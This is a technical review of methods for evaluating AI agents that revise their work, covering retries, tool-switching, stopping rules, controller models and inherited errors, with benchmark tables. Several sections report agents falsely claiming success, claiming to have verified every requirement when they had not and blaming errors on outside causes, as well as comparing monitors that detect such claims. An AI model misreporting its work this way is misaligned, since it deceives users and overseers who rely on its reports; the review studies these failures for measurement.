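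Such breakage was most common on tasks with many requirements. If a revision has an independent 2% chance of breaking each of 18 requirements, it will break at least one about 30% of the time. An evaluator should therefore record which requirements pass after each attempt, not just how many.

### Early and late gains

Agents also differ in when their revisions succeed. Yen and colleagues measure this with the share of the total improvement that comes from the first retry and the share that comes from the last:

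early-gain share = (Seq@2 − Seq@1) / (Seq@5 − Seq@1)

last-gain share = (Seq@5 − Seq@4) / (Seq@5 − Seq@1)

The table shows the number of tasks solved after each attempt on CLBench DKR, the specialist-knowledge benchmark, out of 30.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Early-gain share | Last-gain share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 14 | 15 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
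| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 1 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Gemini has by far the highest early-gain share, but it solved only one more task than Opus on the first retry. Its share is high mainly because it improved little afterwards. If an application allows only one retry, the evaluator should compare Seq@2 directly.

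A last-gain share above zero suggests that further attempts might help, but for both Opus and DeepSeek it comes from a single task. The shares also depend on the feedback. Qwen3.6 Max had an early-gain share of 0.20 here and of 0.50 and 0.57 in two other set-ups. None of these numbers measures whether a late success came from a new approach or from another small correction.

### Why improvement rates by round mislead

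Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) found in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that measuring adaptation by how often each round improves on the last can make the better agent look worse. They gave two Claude models, Sonnet and the weaker Haiku 4.5, four rounds to fix each of 55 issues from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems in public software projects.

The harness stopped calling the model once a task passed and recorded a perfect score for each remaining round. A perfect score can't improve, so a simple improvement rate counts each of those rounds as a failure to improve. Models that solve their tasks sooner therefore get more of these false failures.

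In the published figures for the last round, 158 of 275 Haiku runs and 49 of 275 Sonnet runs still had room to improve. Haiku improved in about 14 of its runs and Sonnet in about 11. Haiku appears slightly better when the rate is computed over all 275 runs (5.1% to 4.0%), but Sonnet's rate is much higher over the runs that could still improve (22.4% to 8.9%).

Leaving out the filled-in rounds doesn't solve the whole problem. Sonnet improved in 41.6% of its 113 remaining runs in the second round and 22.4% of its 49 remaining runs in the fourth. It may have had fewer new approaches left to try, or the easier tasks may have left the pool, as they do with independent retries.

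The average gain per round has this problem too. For Sonnet it fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029, measured on the best score so far in each run. But solved tasks stay in the average and contribute gains of zero, so the figure would shrink even if the agent revised the unsolved tasks as well as ever. (A best-so-far score also hides any later decline, which matters more for deciding when to stop.)

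Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose keeping the set of tasks fixed by running every task in every round, even after it passes, but they did not run this experiment. Agents would also have to revise finished work. A check that takes less compute is to have the same model attempt the tasks that remain unsolved after each round from scratch. If the revisions succeed more often than these fresh attempts, the difference can't come from the difficulty of the tasks.

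The study also doesn't show whether later rounds revised the earlier patch or replaced it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that pass-or-fail results don't distinguish the two and that they didn't compare the patches. They detected no difference between rounds with and without feedback, but the experiment had only about an 11% chance of detecting one.

### When a reliable tool stops working

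Retries on a fixed task test whether an agent can abandon a strategy that never worked. An agent also has to notice when a strategy that used to work stops working. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning.

In the main experiment, agents running in the Hermes harness handled scheduling requests over 90 turns. They had three groups of tools that did the same job, but only one group was reliable at any time. The agents could find out which one only by calling tools and seeing whether the calls succeeded. The reliable group changed after turn 15 and could change again after turns 40 and 65. At each of these two points, Ye split the run into three branches. In one branch, the reliable group switched back to one that had worked before, in another it switched to a different group,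 and in the third it stayed the same.

The branch without a change is the control, which shows what the agent would have done over the same turns if nothing had changed. The table compares it with a branch that shifts after turn 40 to a group that had never worked before.

| Model | Turns completed, no shift | Turns completed, new group | Calls to the reliable group, no shift | Calls to the reliable group, new group |
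|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 52% | 25% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 94% | 66% | 86% | 40% |
| mimo-v2.5 | 100% | 60% | 40% | 17% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 80% | 39% | 70% | 23% |

All four models completed fewer turns after the shift, but the drop was much smaller for gpt-5.5 than for the others. It usually called several tool groups in the same turn, so it often included the reliable one. This is closer to hedging than to adaptation, since three-quarters of its calls still went to tools that no longer worked.

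Ye's main accuracy score penalizes this hedging. It multiplies the shares of calls that went to the reliable group after each shift, so an agent that sends half its calls there after each of two shifts scores only 0.25. Even with no shift after turn 40, gpt-5.5 scored 0.28, although it completed 98% of its turns. A reader who saw only this score might wrongly conclude that gpt-5.5 couldn't adapt. The right measure depends on whether an unnecessary call does harm, as an extra payment would and an extra calendar search usually wouldn't.

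Ye also recorded how often an agent called the same combination of groups on every turn between two shifts. The rate was 9% for gpt-5.5, 50% for deepseek and 66% for the other two. A high rate can indicate rigidity, but an agent that found the right group at once and stayed with it would also have a high rate, so this measure should be interpreted together with the completion rate.

Ye found that some models did much better when told to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. Average accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for gpt-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for deepseek, but only from 0.25 to 0.32 for gemini, and it barely changed for mimo. So gpt-5.5 could follow the shifts but didn't do so by default. Evaluators can test an agent with and without such an instruction to learn both what it can do and what it usually does. The experiment used simulated tools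 and 8 to 16 runs per condition, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the small ones.

### Learning a board game

EBR-bench, from the research organization Epoch AI, tests whether agents improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers, a complex and fairly obscure board game. An agent plays the same opening section many times, can take notes, and can achieve up to 21 objectives. Only its last few games count, so it can use the earlier ones to experiment.

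At launch, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that scores stayed roughly flat over 30 games, far below an expert's 20 objectives. The agents also experimented very little. Before each game, a player builds a deck of cards, and Epoch AI sorted the possible decks into 32 types. Each model used its most common type in at least half of its practice games, and one used the same type in all of them. Counting deck types is a good way to measure changes in strategy, because the count doesn't depend on the agent's explanation or its score.

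Newer models gain more from playing extra games. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page now reports a learning score, which is a model's result in a ten-game run minus its result in a separate two-game run. Each result is the better of the run's last two games, so the longer run doesn't get more chances at a lucky game. At the time of an outside audit in July, learning scores were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two in one setting, and other leading models gained two to three.

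A high score on the final games isn't enough to show learning, because a stronger model may just start out better. At launch, newer models scored higher than older ones but didn't improve more with practice.

GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped after it worked out how to exploit a card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. Earlier models had used the card without discovering its full value, and the best human player in Epoch AI's study had also used it. Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure broader learning. The ban was reasonable for that purpose, but discovering the trick was a change of strategy, and an evaluator interested in such discoveries would want results both with and without the ban. Epoch AI plans to run new models both ways.

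### Fast progress on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests adaptation within a single game. The agent enters an unfamiliar puzzle without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. R&D World reported a best score of 0.50%, from Opus 4.6. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3%, an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

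The score depends on whether an agent finishes a level and how many actions it needs. The standard for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. An agent that solves a level by trying everything therefore scores lower than one that quickly works out the rules. With a different set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

The rise from under 1% to 70.3% is strong evidence that models have become much better at learning the rules of a new environment from experience. It's weaker evidence that they have become better at changing strategy after a failure. An agent that sticks with a bad idea will waste actions and lose points, but an efficient solution could come from a good first guess or from quickly dropping a bad one. The games' rules are also deterministic, so the benchmark doesn't test how agents respond to random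 or unannounced changes like those in Ye's experiment.

GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100%, but on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. The standard set-up is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. ARC Prize reports results from both, using the standard set-up to compare models under the same conditions and the adapted one to show how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it.

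The set-up affected scores more than reasoning effort did. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted set-up with reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% on the standard set-up at maximum effort. Much of the model's apparent failure to adapt on the standard set-up may therefore be a failure to retain what it had already worked out.

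## Testing whether the agent stops at the right time

An agent can revise its work well and still get a poor result by stopping at the wrong time. It can stop before the task is finished, or keep going when further rounds only waste resources or make the work worse. An evaluator can measure these errors only if the agent decides when to stop, and many closed-loop tests don't let it.

### Three ways to end a run

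In tests such as Seq@K, the harness stops the run as soon as the verifier accepts an attempt, so the agent doesn't have to recognize that it has succeeded and can't spoil a correct solution by continuing to work.

In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured how often coding agents break a correct solution by continuing to work. They let agents work on real software issues until the agents stopped, saved the code after every step, and later ran the hidden tests on each saved version. Between 1% and 8% of the runs that reached a correct solution ended with a wrong one. The rate was 8% for Laguna-XS.2 on SWE-bench Multilingual, where the model solved 48.0% of the tasks. A harness that stopped each run at the first correct solution would have missed these failures and reported about 52%.

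A run can also end because the budget runs out, and then the evaluator doesn't learn whether the agent thought it had finished. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to control a simulated two-armed robot and to report success or failure at the end. Claude Sonnet 5 gave no verdict in 70 of its 75 attempts, and 69 of those had hit a limit.

Only the third rule, in which the agent decides when to stop, tests the agent's judgment. The agent ends the run and states whether it succeeded, and a hidden verifier checks the result without showing the agent the outcome. If a separate controller decides when to stop, the test measures the controller's judgment instead. The run still needs a budget limit, but it should be high enough that few runs reach it.

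### Comparing the agent's claim with the verdict

Lyu and colleagues compared each claim with the verifier's verdict. The table counts the 75 attempts by each of their three strongest systems.

| Agent's claim | Verdict | What it suggests | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Pass | It stopped correctly | 54 | 36 | 30 |
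| Success | Fail | It stopped on unfinished work without knowing it | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Failure | Pass | It didn't recognize its success | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failure | Fail | It gave up and knew it had failed | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| None | Pass | It may have kept going after it had finished | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| None | Fail | It ran out of budget | 3 | 11 | 18 |

*Done Is Not Correct* (2026), a study of agents that use design software, recommends reporting how often the agent claims success together with

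claim precision = correct success claims / all success claims

Precision is 95% for Astra and 73% for both Opus systems. But precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. An agent that claims success every time has a precision equal to its success rate, even though its claims don't distinguish successes from failures.

The share of failures that the agent reports as successes is a better measure of its judgment. It is 15% for Astra, 34% for Opus in the reference harness and 27% for Opus in Claude Code. Opus's share is lower in Claude Code because more of its failures there hit a limit before it could make any claim. Among failures where Opus did make a claim, it reported success in 13 of 27 in the reference harness and 11 of 23 in Claude Code, or 48% in both.

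An agent can report failure honestly and still have stopped too early. If it gave up with most of its budget left, one more round might have succeeded, and the table can't show whether it would have.

### False success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) defines a false success as a case where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment shows that it hasn't. An airline agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund has gone through when the database contains no refund.

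Advani looked at failed runs from two benchmarks. In τ²-bench, agents handle customer-service requests. In AppWorld, they write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, and record in a database whether they succeeded.

| Setting | Failed runs | False successes |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 895 | 47% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% |
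| AppWorld, runs with an explicit claim | 1,879 | 75.8% |

On τ²-bench, the share of failures in which the agent falsely claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action must have worked instead of checking. In the telecom tasks, the simulated user can also operate tools and see the results, which may discourage false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because no other domain in the study works this way.

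The AppWorld figure leaves out runs that ended without a claim. The published counts show 1,042 of these for the same two agent designs. If they all failed, false successes would make up 49% of failures instead of 76%. The models tested on AppWorld are also old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

Newer agents still make many false claims of completion. *RUIBench* (2026), another robot benchmark, reports that 82.1% of failed runs with Claude Code and 70.9% with Codex ended in a claim of completion. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), 35 of 45 failed runs ended with a report that the agent had verified every requirement. In three of these runs, the agent had noticed a discrepancy and blamed it on something outside its own work. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's reports on its Claude 5 models now include scores for false completion claims.

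An agent can reach a false success even after a lot of work. On the hardest AppWorld tasks, agents made an average of 51 calls to the apps before a false success and 34 before an honest failure. On the easiest tasks, they made fewer calls before a false success (23) than before an honest failure (37). More rounds may not help an agent that has already worked for a long time and misread the result.

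### Detecting false success

Advani tested whether other programs could detect false successes from the record of a run. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success, so guessing scores 0.5.

On τ²-bench, five language models acting as judges scored at most 0.64, even with the full task specification. They tended to accept confident closing messages. A simple statistical classifier based on words and word pairs scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. On AppWorld, a classifier based on the sequence of app calls scored 0.95 at distinguishing false successes from honest failures, while the best judge scored 0.54.

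Advani also reports that when each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of τ²-bench runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge, because the reported precision (50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge) implies that false successes were about 7% of the classifier's runs but about 45% of the judge's. The judge could therefore find at most about 22% of them by flagging 10% of its runs. The AUROC scores don't depend on the share of false successes, so they are stronger evidence that the classifier performed better.

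Even so, half of the runs it flagged were false alarms. The classifier also transferred poorly, scoring about 0.7 when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Advani recommends using it to choose which runs a person should review, and checking the environment directly when mistakes would be serious.

A judge may do better when it can see the outcome. In *RUIBench*, a fresh judge that saw only the final camera images, which the agent had also received, recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had usually made these claims without looking again.

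### Stopping when its own tests pass

Coding agents often rely on their own tests to decide when to stop. In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write tests for a missing function in a Python project and then write the function. After each round, the model saw its test results and could revise the code or the tests, or finish, with a limit of ten rounds. The model succeeded if its code passed the project's own tests, which it couldn't see.

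For each round, the researchers compared the share of tasks on which the code passed the model's own tests (the Match Rate) with the share on which the model chose to stop (the End Rate).

| Model | Stopping behavior | Hidden-test success, 1 round | Up to 5 rounds | Up to 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Rarely stopped in the first round, even when its tests passed | 76.5% | 88.1% | 90.8% |
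| GPT-5-mini | End Rate always below Match Rate | 69.9% | 77.4% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | End Rate above Match Rate from the middle rounds on | 54.5% | 58.5% | 59.3% |

Qwen must have stopped on some tasks while its own tests were still failing. The opposite pattern for GPT-5-mini doesn't prove that it always waited for its tests to pass, because it may have stopped on tasks where they were failing. For each task, an evaluator should record both whether the agent stopped and whether its own tests had passed.

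DeepSeek was the slowest model to stop and gained the most from the extra rounds. Yu and colleagues think stopping late partly explains this gain, but DeepSeek also wrote the best tests, which could explain it too, and the study compared only three models. Making Qwen continue after it tried to stop would help separate the two explanations.

Passing its own tests isn't enough reason for an agent to stop. Most of the programs that failed the hidden tests had passed the model's own tests. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports a similar problem in ten command-line agents, which checked their solutions in 99.5% of cases but still missed many errors. The small models that failed the firmware tasks had likewise tested their code dozens of times.

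### Continuing after the best result

It's harder to say when an agent has gone on too long. Cim and colleagues found that in successful runs by their two main models, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the first correct solution. Depending on the setting, 48% to 63% of those later steps were tests and other checks. Some of these checks are useful, because an agent that can't see the hidden tests needs evidence that its code works. The share of steps after the first correct solution is therefore the most that perfect stopping could save.

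*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested late stopping on a research task in which each attempt is expensive. An agent designs training data for a smaller language model, a fixed system trains the model, and the agent sees the model's score before it designs the next dataset. Four agents each worked on six benchmarks, and the 24 runs had a median of 4.5 valid attempts.

A later attempt beat the first in 14 runs. In 23 runs, the agent continued after reaching its best selection score (the score it sees during the search). Of these, 18 ended with a lower-scoring attempt, and the other 5 only matched the best score again.

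Meng and colleagues conclude that agents don't consistently turn feedback into improvement. The 18 and the 5 sound worse than they are, however. A run can't end above its own best score, so any run that continues past its best can only tie it or end lower. And if a run's four or five attempts came in random order, the last would be the best about a quarter of the time, which fits the 6 of 24 runs where the last attempt matched the best. Random order would also make some later attempt beat the first in roughly three-quarters of runs, more than the 14 of 24 observed. The results therefore give little sign that the agents were learning from round to round.

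In Meng and colleagues' experiments, stopping late cost money but may not have lowered the final results, because the agent could submit any earlier version. In the 12 runs for which they report the choice, the agent always submitted a version with its best selection score. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Sonnet 5's selection score rose from 4.49% to 7.87% by the time it had spent $75, and it then spent another $82 without improving the score.

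### First, best or last?

An evaluator who reports one score for a series of revisions has to choose which version's score to report. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Write, Execute, Refine*, trained a small model to revise a "skill", a page of written instructions for a tool-using agent, and measured the agent's success after each revision. The agent solved 68.83% of the tasks without any skill and 75.27% with SkillOpt, the strongest rival method.

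| Revisions | Average success | Compared with no skill | Compared with SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first version) | 67.28% | −1.55 | −7.99 |
| 1 | 70.67% | +1.84 | −4.60 |
| 2 (best) | 76.63% | +7.80 | +1.36 |
| 3 (last) | 75.33% | +6.50 | +0.06 |

Written skills appear to do slight harm judging by the first version. The method appears to beat its strongest rival judging by the best version, and to tie with it judging by the last. The drop after the third revision is a net loss of two tasks out of 150, which is too small to show that the revision did damage.

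The last version is the right one to report if the user will receive whatever the loop produces at the end. Reporting the best version is appropriate only if the system can identify it before the final test. All four averages in the table come from the test tasks, so an evaluator who chose to stop after two revisions because of them would be using test results to select the version.

The highest of several scores is usually partly due to luck. Suppose that ten versions of a program would each solve 50% of tasks in the long run, and the evaluator tests each on 100 tasks. A typical score will be about 5 points too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average, even though no version is better than the others. In a fresh test, the winner would score about 50% on average.

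The loop therefore needs a selection score to choose the version and a separate final test to report its quality. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment on machine-learning competitions in which choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of competitions with a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. No real competitor could choose this way, but the gap shows how much selecting by validation score can hurt the result.

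In *RSIBench-Data*, the official score differed from the best selection score by an average of 3.89 points in those 12 runs. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 64% to 52% on a science test, while another agent's rose from 48.3% to 53.3% on competition mathematics. Running the chosen version again removes some of the luck. But both scores used the same tasks, so the rerun can't show whether the agent had fitted its data to them, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge.

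### Patience rules and fixed caps

If a loop has no reliable sign of success, such as a convergence test for a simulation, the harness can still use a simple stopping rule. A fixed cap ends the loop after a set number of rounds. A patience rule ends it after a set number of rounds without improvement, an idea that *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) traces to model training in machine learning.

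In *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation*, Mohr, Gandarela and colleagues (2026) recommend a moderate cap on the number of rounds for agents that turn questions into database queries. On Spider, a set of such questions, most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. GPT-5's score rose from about 85% to 95%, then stayed level. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 59.5% to 78.4%, but it and another small model lost 5 to 8 points between the third and sixth rounds.

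Some of these losses began with a wrong hypothesis. The agent invented a table or condition in an early round, then refined the query around it in later rounds instead of removing it, which made the query more elaborate but no more correct. On BIRD, a harder benchmark, the best results came after three or four rounds, so Mohr and colleagues suggest setting the cap separately for each model and benchmark. They chose the cap using the same questions they used to report accuracy, which may make three rounds look slightly better than they are.

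A patience rule adapts to each run, but it can end a slow search just before it succeeds. In *RSIBench-Data*, Claude Sonnet 5 stayed below 15% on competition mathematics for eight valid attempts, then jumped to 55%. A strict patience rule could have stopped it before the jump. A drop in the score isn't a good reason to stop either, since *TraceML* (2026) reports that Codex recovered from 89% of the drops below its best score.

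Some patience rules are based on the answer instead of the score. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proposes ending a loop when successive drafts express nearly the same thing. This avoids paying for repetition, but an agent stuck on a wrong hypothesis also produces stable drafts, so stability doesn't show that the answer is right.

Many systems combine several stopping rules. The robot-programming agent in *PyRUA-Dex* (2026) stops when its program works on most held-out object layouts, when its success rates stop improving, or when it has used 1,500 training layouts. The system then picks the version that did best on the held-out layouts, which may be an earlier one.

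In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025), language models trying to make programs run faster often stopped too early, either after one large gain or after several failures. The harness could then ask the model to continue.

The same kind of request can test an agent's stopping decision. When the agent stops, the evaluator saves its work and claim, asks it to keep going until the budget runs out, and afterwards scores every version with the hidden verifier. The agent stopped too early if the saved version fails and a later one passes, and too late if the saved version fails but an earlier one passed. The evaluator can also work out what a three-round cap or a patience rule would have returned on the same runs, and compare those results and their costs with the agent's choice. The request should be neutral and follow every stop. Otherwise the agent could take it as a sign that its work had failed.

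## Separating loop control from execution skill and inherited errors

A long run can fail because the agent chose the wrong next step, because it couldn't carry out the right one, or because its earlier work was broken. The final score is the same in all three cases, but each needs a different fix.

One task in *EvoCode-Bench*, where agents build a program over many rounds, shows how hard it is to tell the causes of failure apart. *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt*, a summary of the benchmark, describes how the agent writes `buildctl`, a tool that builds several pieces of software at once. In the first round, the tool must keep building the other pieces when one fails. In the fifth, it must instead start nothing new after a failure and mark the remaining pieces as cancelled. An agent that fails the fifth round may have worked on the wrong part of the program, or found the right part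 and written faulty code. Or its first version may never have recorded which pieces had started, which the new rule requires.

To separate these causes, an evaluator has to change one and keep the others fixed. *LoopArena* changes the model that makes the decisions, while *EvoCode-Bench* changes the workspace the agent starts from. Unlike the diagnosis tests, neither relies on the agent's explanation of the failure.

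### One model directs, another writes the code

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopArena*, split the agent in two. A model called the worker writes the code, and a second model, the controller, tells it what to do next. In the main experiments the worker is always Qwen3.7-Plus, so any difference between two controllers comes from their instructions or from chance. One control cycle works like this:

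1. The worker carries out an assignment and hands back. Its first assignment is only to look over the project's files and find out what already exists.
2. A reporter, which is a temporary copy of the worker, writes a four-part report. It covers the task and its constraints, the work so far, the evidence from tests, and the unresolved problems. The reporter can read files but can't run or change anything, and it cites the worker's steps as evidence.
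3. The harness gives the controller this report, the full text of the cited steps, and the number of worker turns left.
4. The controller decides to advance the work, ask for a check, or stop. Unless it stops, it writes the next assignment, including the required outcomes, anything the worker must not do, and when to hand back.
5. The worker starts the new assignment. If the controller has stopped, the harness sends the files to a hidden evaluator.

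In one recorded cycle, the program had to read its settings from a second source. According to the report, the worker had only looked around, and every feature was still missing. The controller then told the worker to add the second source for part of the program, keep the existing behavior, and run focused checks.

Two baselines have no controller. In the no-control baseline, the worker receives the task once and works alone until it finishes. In the fixed-control baseline, the harness restates the goal each time the worker ends its turn, until the worker declares the task complete.

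### Single decisions, task slices and full tasks

*LoopArena* tests controllers in three settings. In the first, which has 160 single decisions, the controller reads one report and must pick the best of four assignments. In one example, the worker has been removing support for old versions of Django, a web framework, and the report shows that an unused dependency remains. The right choice is to remove it. Two of the wrong choices are to remove dependencies that the project still needs, and the third is to leave the unused one in place and inspect the project again.

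Wang and colleagues determined the right answers by running each of the four assignments twice from the same saved state. They kept a question only if the same assignment won both times. An assignment won if it alone led to success, or did so in fewer control cycles or worker turns than the others.

Some of these answers may still be due to luck. If the four assignments were equally good and each replay had a winner, the two replays would agree a quarter of the time. This may partly explain why controllers chose correctly on only 27% to 34% of the 67 questions based on LoopsBench, one of the three source benchmarks. Guessing would give 25%. On the other 93 questions, GPT-5.5 chose correctly 87% of the time.

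The second setting has 80 task slices. Each starts from a prepared workspace in which the earlier stages are correct, and the controller and worker complete only the next stage. The third setting has the 80 full tasks that the slices came from, each started from the beginning. Wang and colleagues ran every slice and full task three times, for 240 runs per controller in each setting.

### Restating the goal does nearly as well

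| Who directs the worker | Single decisions correct | Success on slices | Success on full tasks | Cost per full run | Full tasks solved at least once in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 49.2% | 27.50% | $2.61 | 29 |
| Goal restated | – | 55.0% | 31.25% | $9.47 | 29 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 43.1% | 55.8% | 33.75% | $11.58 | 35 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 60.6% | 56.7% | 34.17% | $12.69 | 34 |
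| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.6% | 50.8% | 28.33% | $32.66 | 32 |
| GLM 5.2 | 54.4% | 40.4% | 24.17% | $11.97 | 27 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.9% | 56.7% | 36.25% | $34.68 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.3% | 58.8% | 33.75% | $20.63 | 33 |

(One sentence in the paper gives Opus 4.8 a score of 58.75% on full tasks, but the results table shows that this is its score on slices.)

The best controller beat a harness that only repeated the goal by five percentage points, or 12 of 240 runs. Two of the six controllers did worse than this harness, and GLM 5.2 did worse than no control. The three runs of each task usually had the same outcome. With the goal restated, 71 of the 80 tasks either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three. The 240 runs therefore provide little more information than 80 independent runs would, and the five-point lead could come from a handful of tasks.

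GPT-5.5 did better as a controller than goal restatement on only one of the three groups of tasks, SlopCodeBench, where the program has to pass a series of checkpoints. The worker succeeded there in 16 of 63 runs under GPT-5.5, compared with 3 when the harness restated the goal. On BeyondSWE, which covers a broader mix of software engineering work, the worker succeeded in 21 of 87 runs alone and in 17 to 22 under the six controllers. The worker's coding ability was probably the main limit on BeyondSWE, since changing the controller made so little difference.

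Good direction may also be poor value for money. Three uncontrolled runs cost $7.83 and solved 29 of the 80 tasks (36.25%) at least once. GPT-5.5 solved the same share per run, for $34.68. The cheaper option requires a verifier that can identify the successful run, and the costs assume no prompt caching (a discount for text the model has already processed), so they overstate the usual cost of long runs. Still, controllers, like feedback, should be compared with independent retries.

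DeepSeek's own calls cost $0.15 per run, the least of any controller, but its instructions kept the worker running for an average of 331 turns, which brought the total to $32.66. GPT-5.5's worker took 356 turns, compared with 211 when the harness restated the goal. Both had the same limit, but some of GPT-5.5's gain may come from making the worker continue for longer, regardless of what the instructions were. One test would be to keep restating the goal after the worker reports that it has finished, until it has used as many turns as it did under GPT-5.5.

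GLM 5.2's low score is also partly due to responses that were cut off. In 271 of its 1,849 responses on full tasks, it hit the output length limit, nearly always while still reasoning and before giving an instruction. The benchmark counts this as a failure. GLM rarely failed to give a valid answer on single decisions, and there it did better than Qwen3.6, which beat it easily on full tasks.

Using the same worker throughout lets us compare controllers, but the scores still depend on the worker. Wang and colleagues also tried DeepSeek as the worker on 20 of the full tasks. With Qwen3.6 as the controller, successes fell from 28 of 60 runs to 20. That drop of 8 is nearly as large as the gap of 9 between the best and worst of the four controllers with the original worker (28 and 19). The controllers' ranking stayed roughly the same.

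The reporter can also cause failures. If it leaves out a failed test, the controller may make a sensible decision based on a misleading report. An evaluator could check for this by having a person correct the report at the point where a run went wrong and letting the controller decide again.

### Starting from correct work

*EvoCode-Bench* varies the code an agent starts from while keeping the whole agent the same. Shen and colleagues tested 13 agents on 26 tasks with 227 rounds in total. They ran the agents both in isolated rounds, which start from correct code, and in persistent runs, which build on the agent's own earlier work. Both settings use the same instructions and tests, and the tests also check every earlier requirement that still applies.

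In rounds 3 to 8, agents passed 52% to 57% of isolated rounds, with no clear decline. The pass rate in persistent runs fell steeply. The last column of the table gives the share of runs that passed each round, counting only those that had passed the round before. It stops at round 5 because some tasks are shorter, so later rounds cover a different set of tasks.

| Round | Tasks with this many rounds | Passed in persistent runs | Passed, out of those that passed the previous round |
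|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 46.7% | – |
| 2 | 26 | 36.4% | 78% |
| 3 | 26 | 26.9% | 74% |
| 4 | 26 | 22.8% | 85% |
| 5 | 26 | 21.3% | 93% |
| 8 | 17 | 15.8% | – |
| 10 | 5 | 7.7% | – |

The round 10 figure is based on only five tasks, so 7.7% means that 5 of the 65 agent-task pairs reached that round.

Persistent rounds are scored on the best of four runs, while isolated rounds get a single attempt. This favors the persistent runs, so it can't explain why they score lower in later rounds. In round 1, when neither test inherits earlier work, the persistent score is higher. With one attempt each, the later gap would be even wider. At round 3, 26.9% of combinations passed in at least one run, but only 7.7% passed in all four.

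### Why persistent scores have to fall

Shen and colleagues attribute much of the decline to problems that build up in the agent's workspace. These problems probably cause some of the decline, but the comparison doesn't show how much, because a failed round ends the run and every later round counts as a failure.

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of passing any round, regardless of the quality of its earlier code. It would pass 80% of isolated rounds at every stage. In a single persistent run, it would have a 33% chance of getting through round 5 and an 11% chance of getting through round 10. Persistent scores would fall steeply even though the inherited code did no harm.

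Shen and colleagues also report that agents starting from correct code could solve 57.0% of the rounds that failed in persistent runs. Most of those rounds were almost certainly never attempted, so this result is not direct evidence that earlier work caused the failures. The analysis counts 2,931 failures at round 7, but the paper's token-use data include only 699 passes at round 6, and an agent can't attempt round 7 without passing round 6. The 57.0% is close to the usual success rate on isolated rounds because that is mostly what it measures.

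In the last column of the table, 74% to 93% of the agents that passed one round also passed the next. These are mostly stronger agents on easier tasks, and they have up to four runs, so the high rates also don't show that agents do better with their own code. A fairer comparison would take only the rounds that an agent reached in its own workspace and check how often it passes the same rounds from correct code, with one attempt in each case. The published results include the scores for each attempt and round, so this comparison wouldn't require running any more agents.

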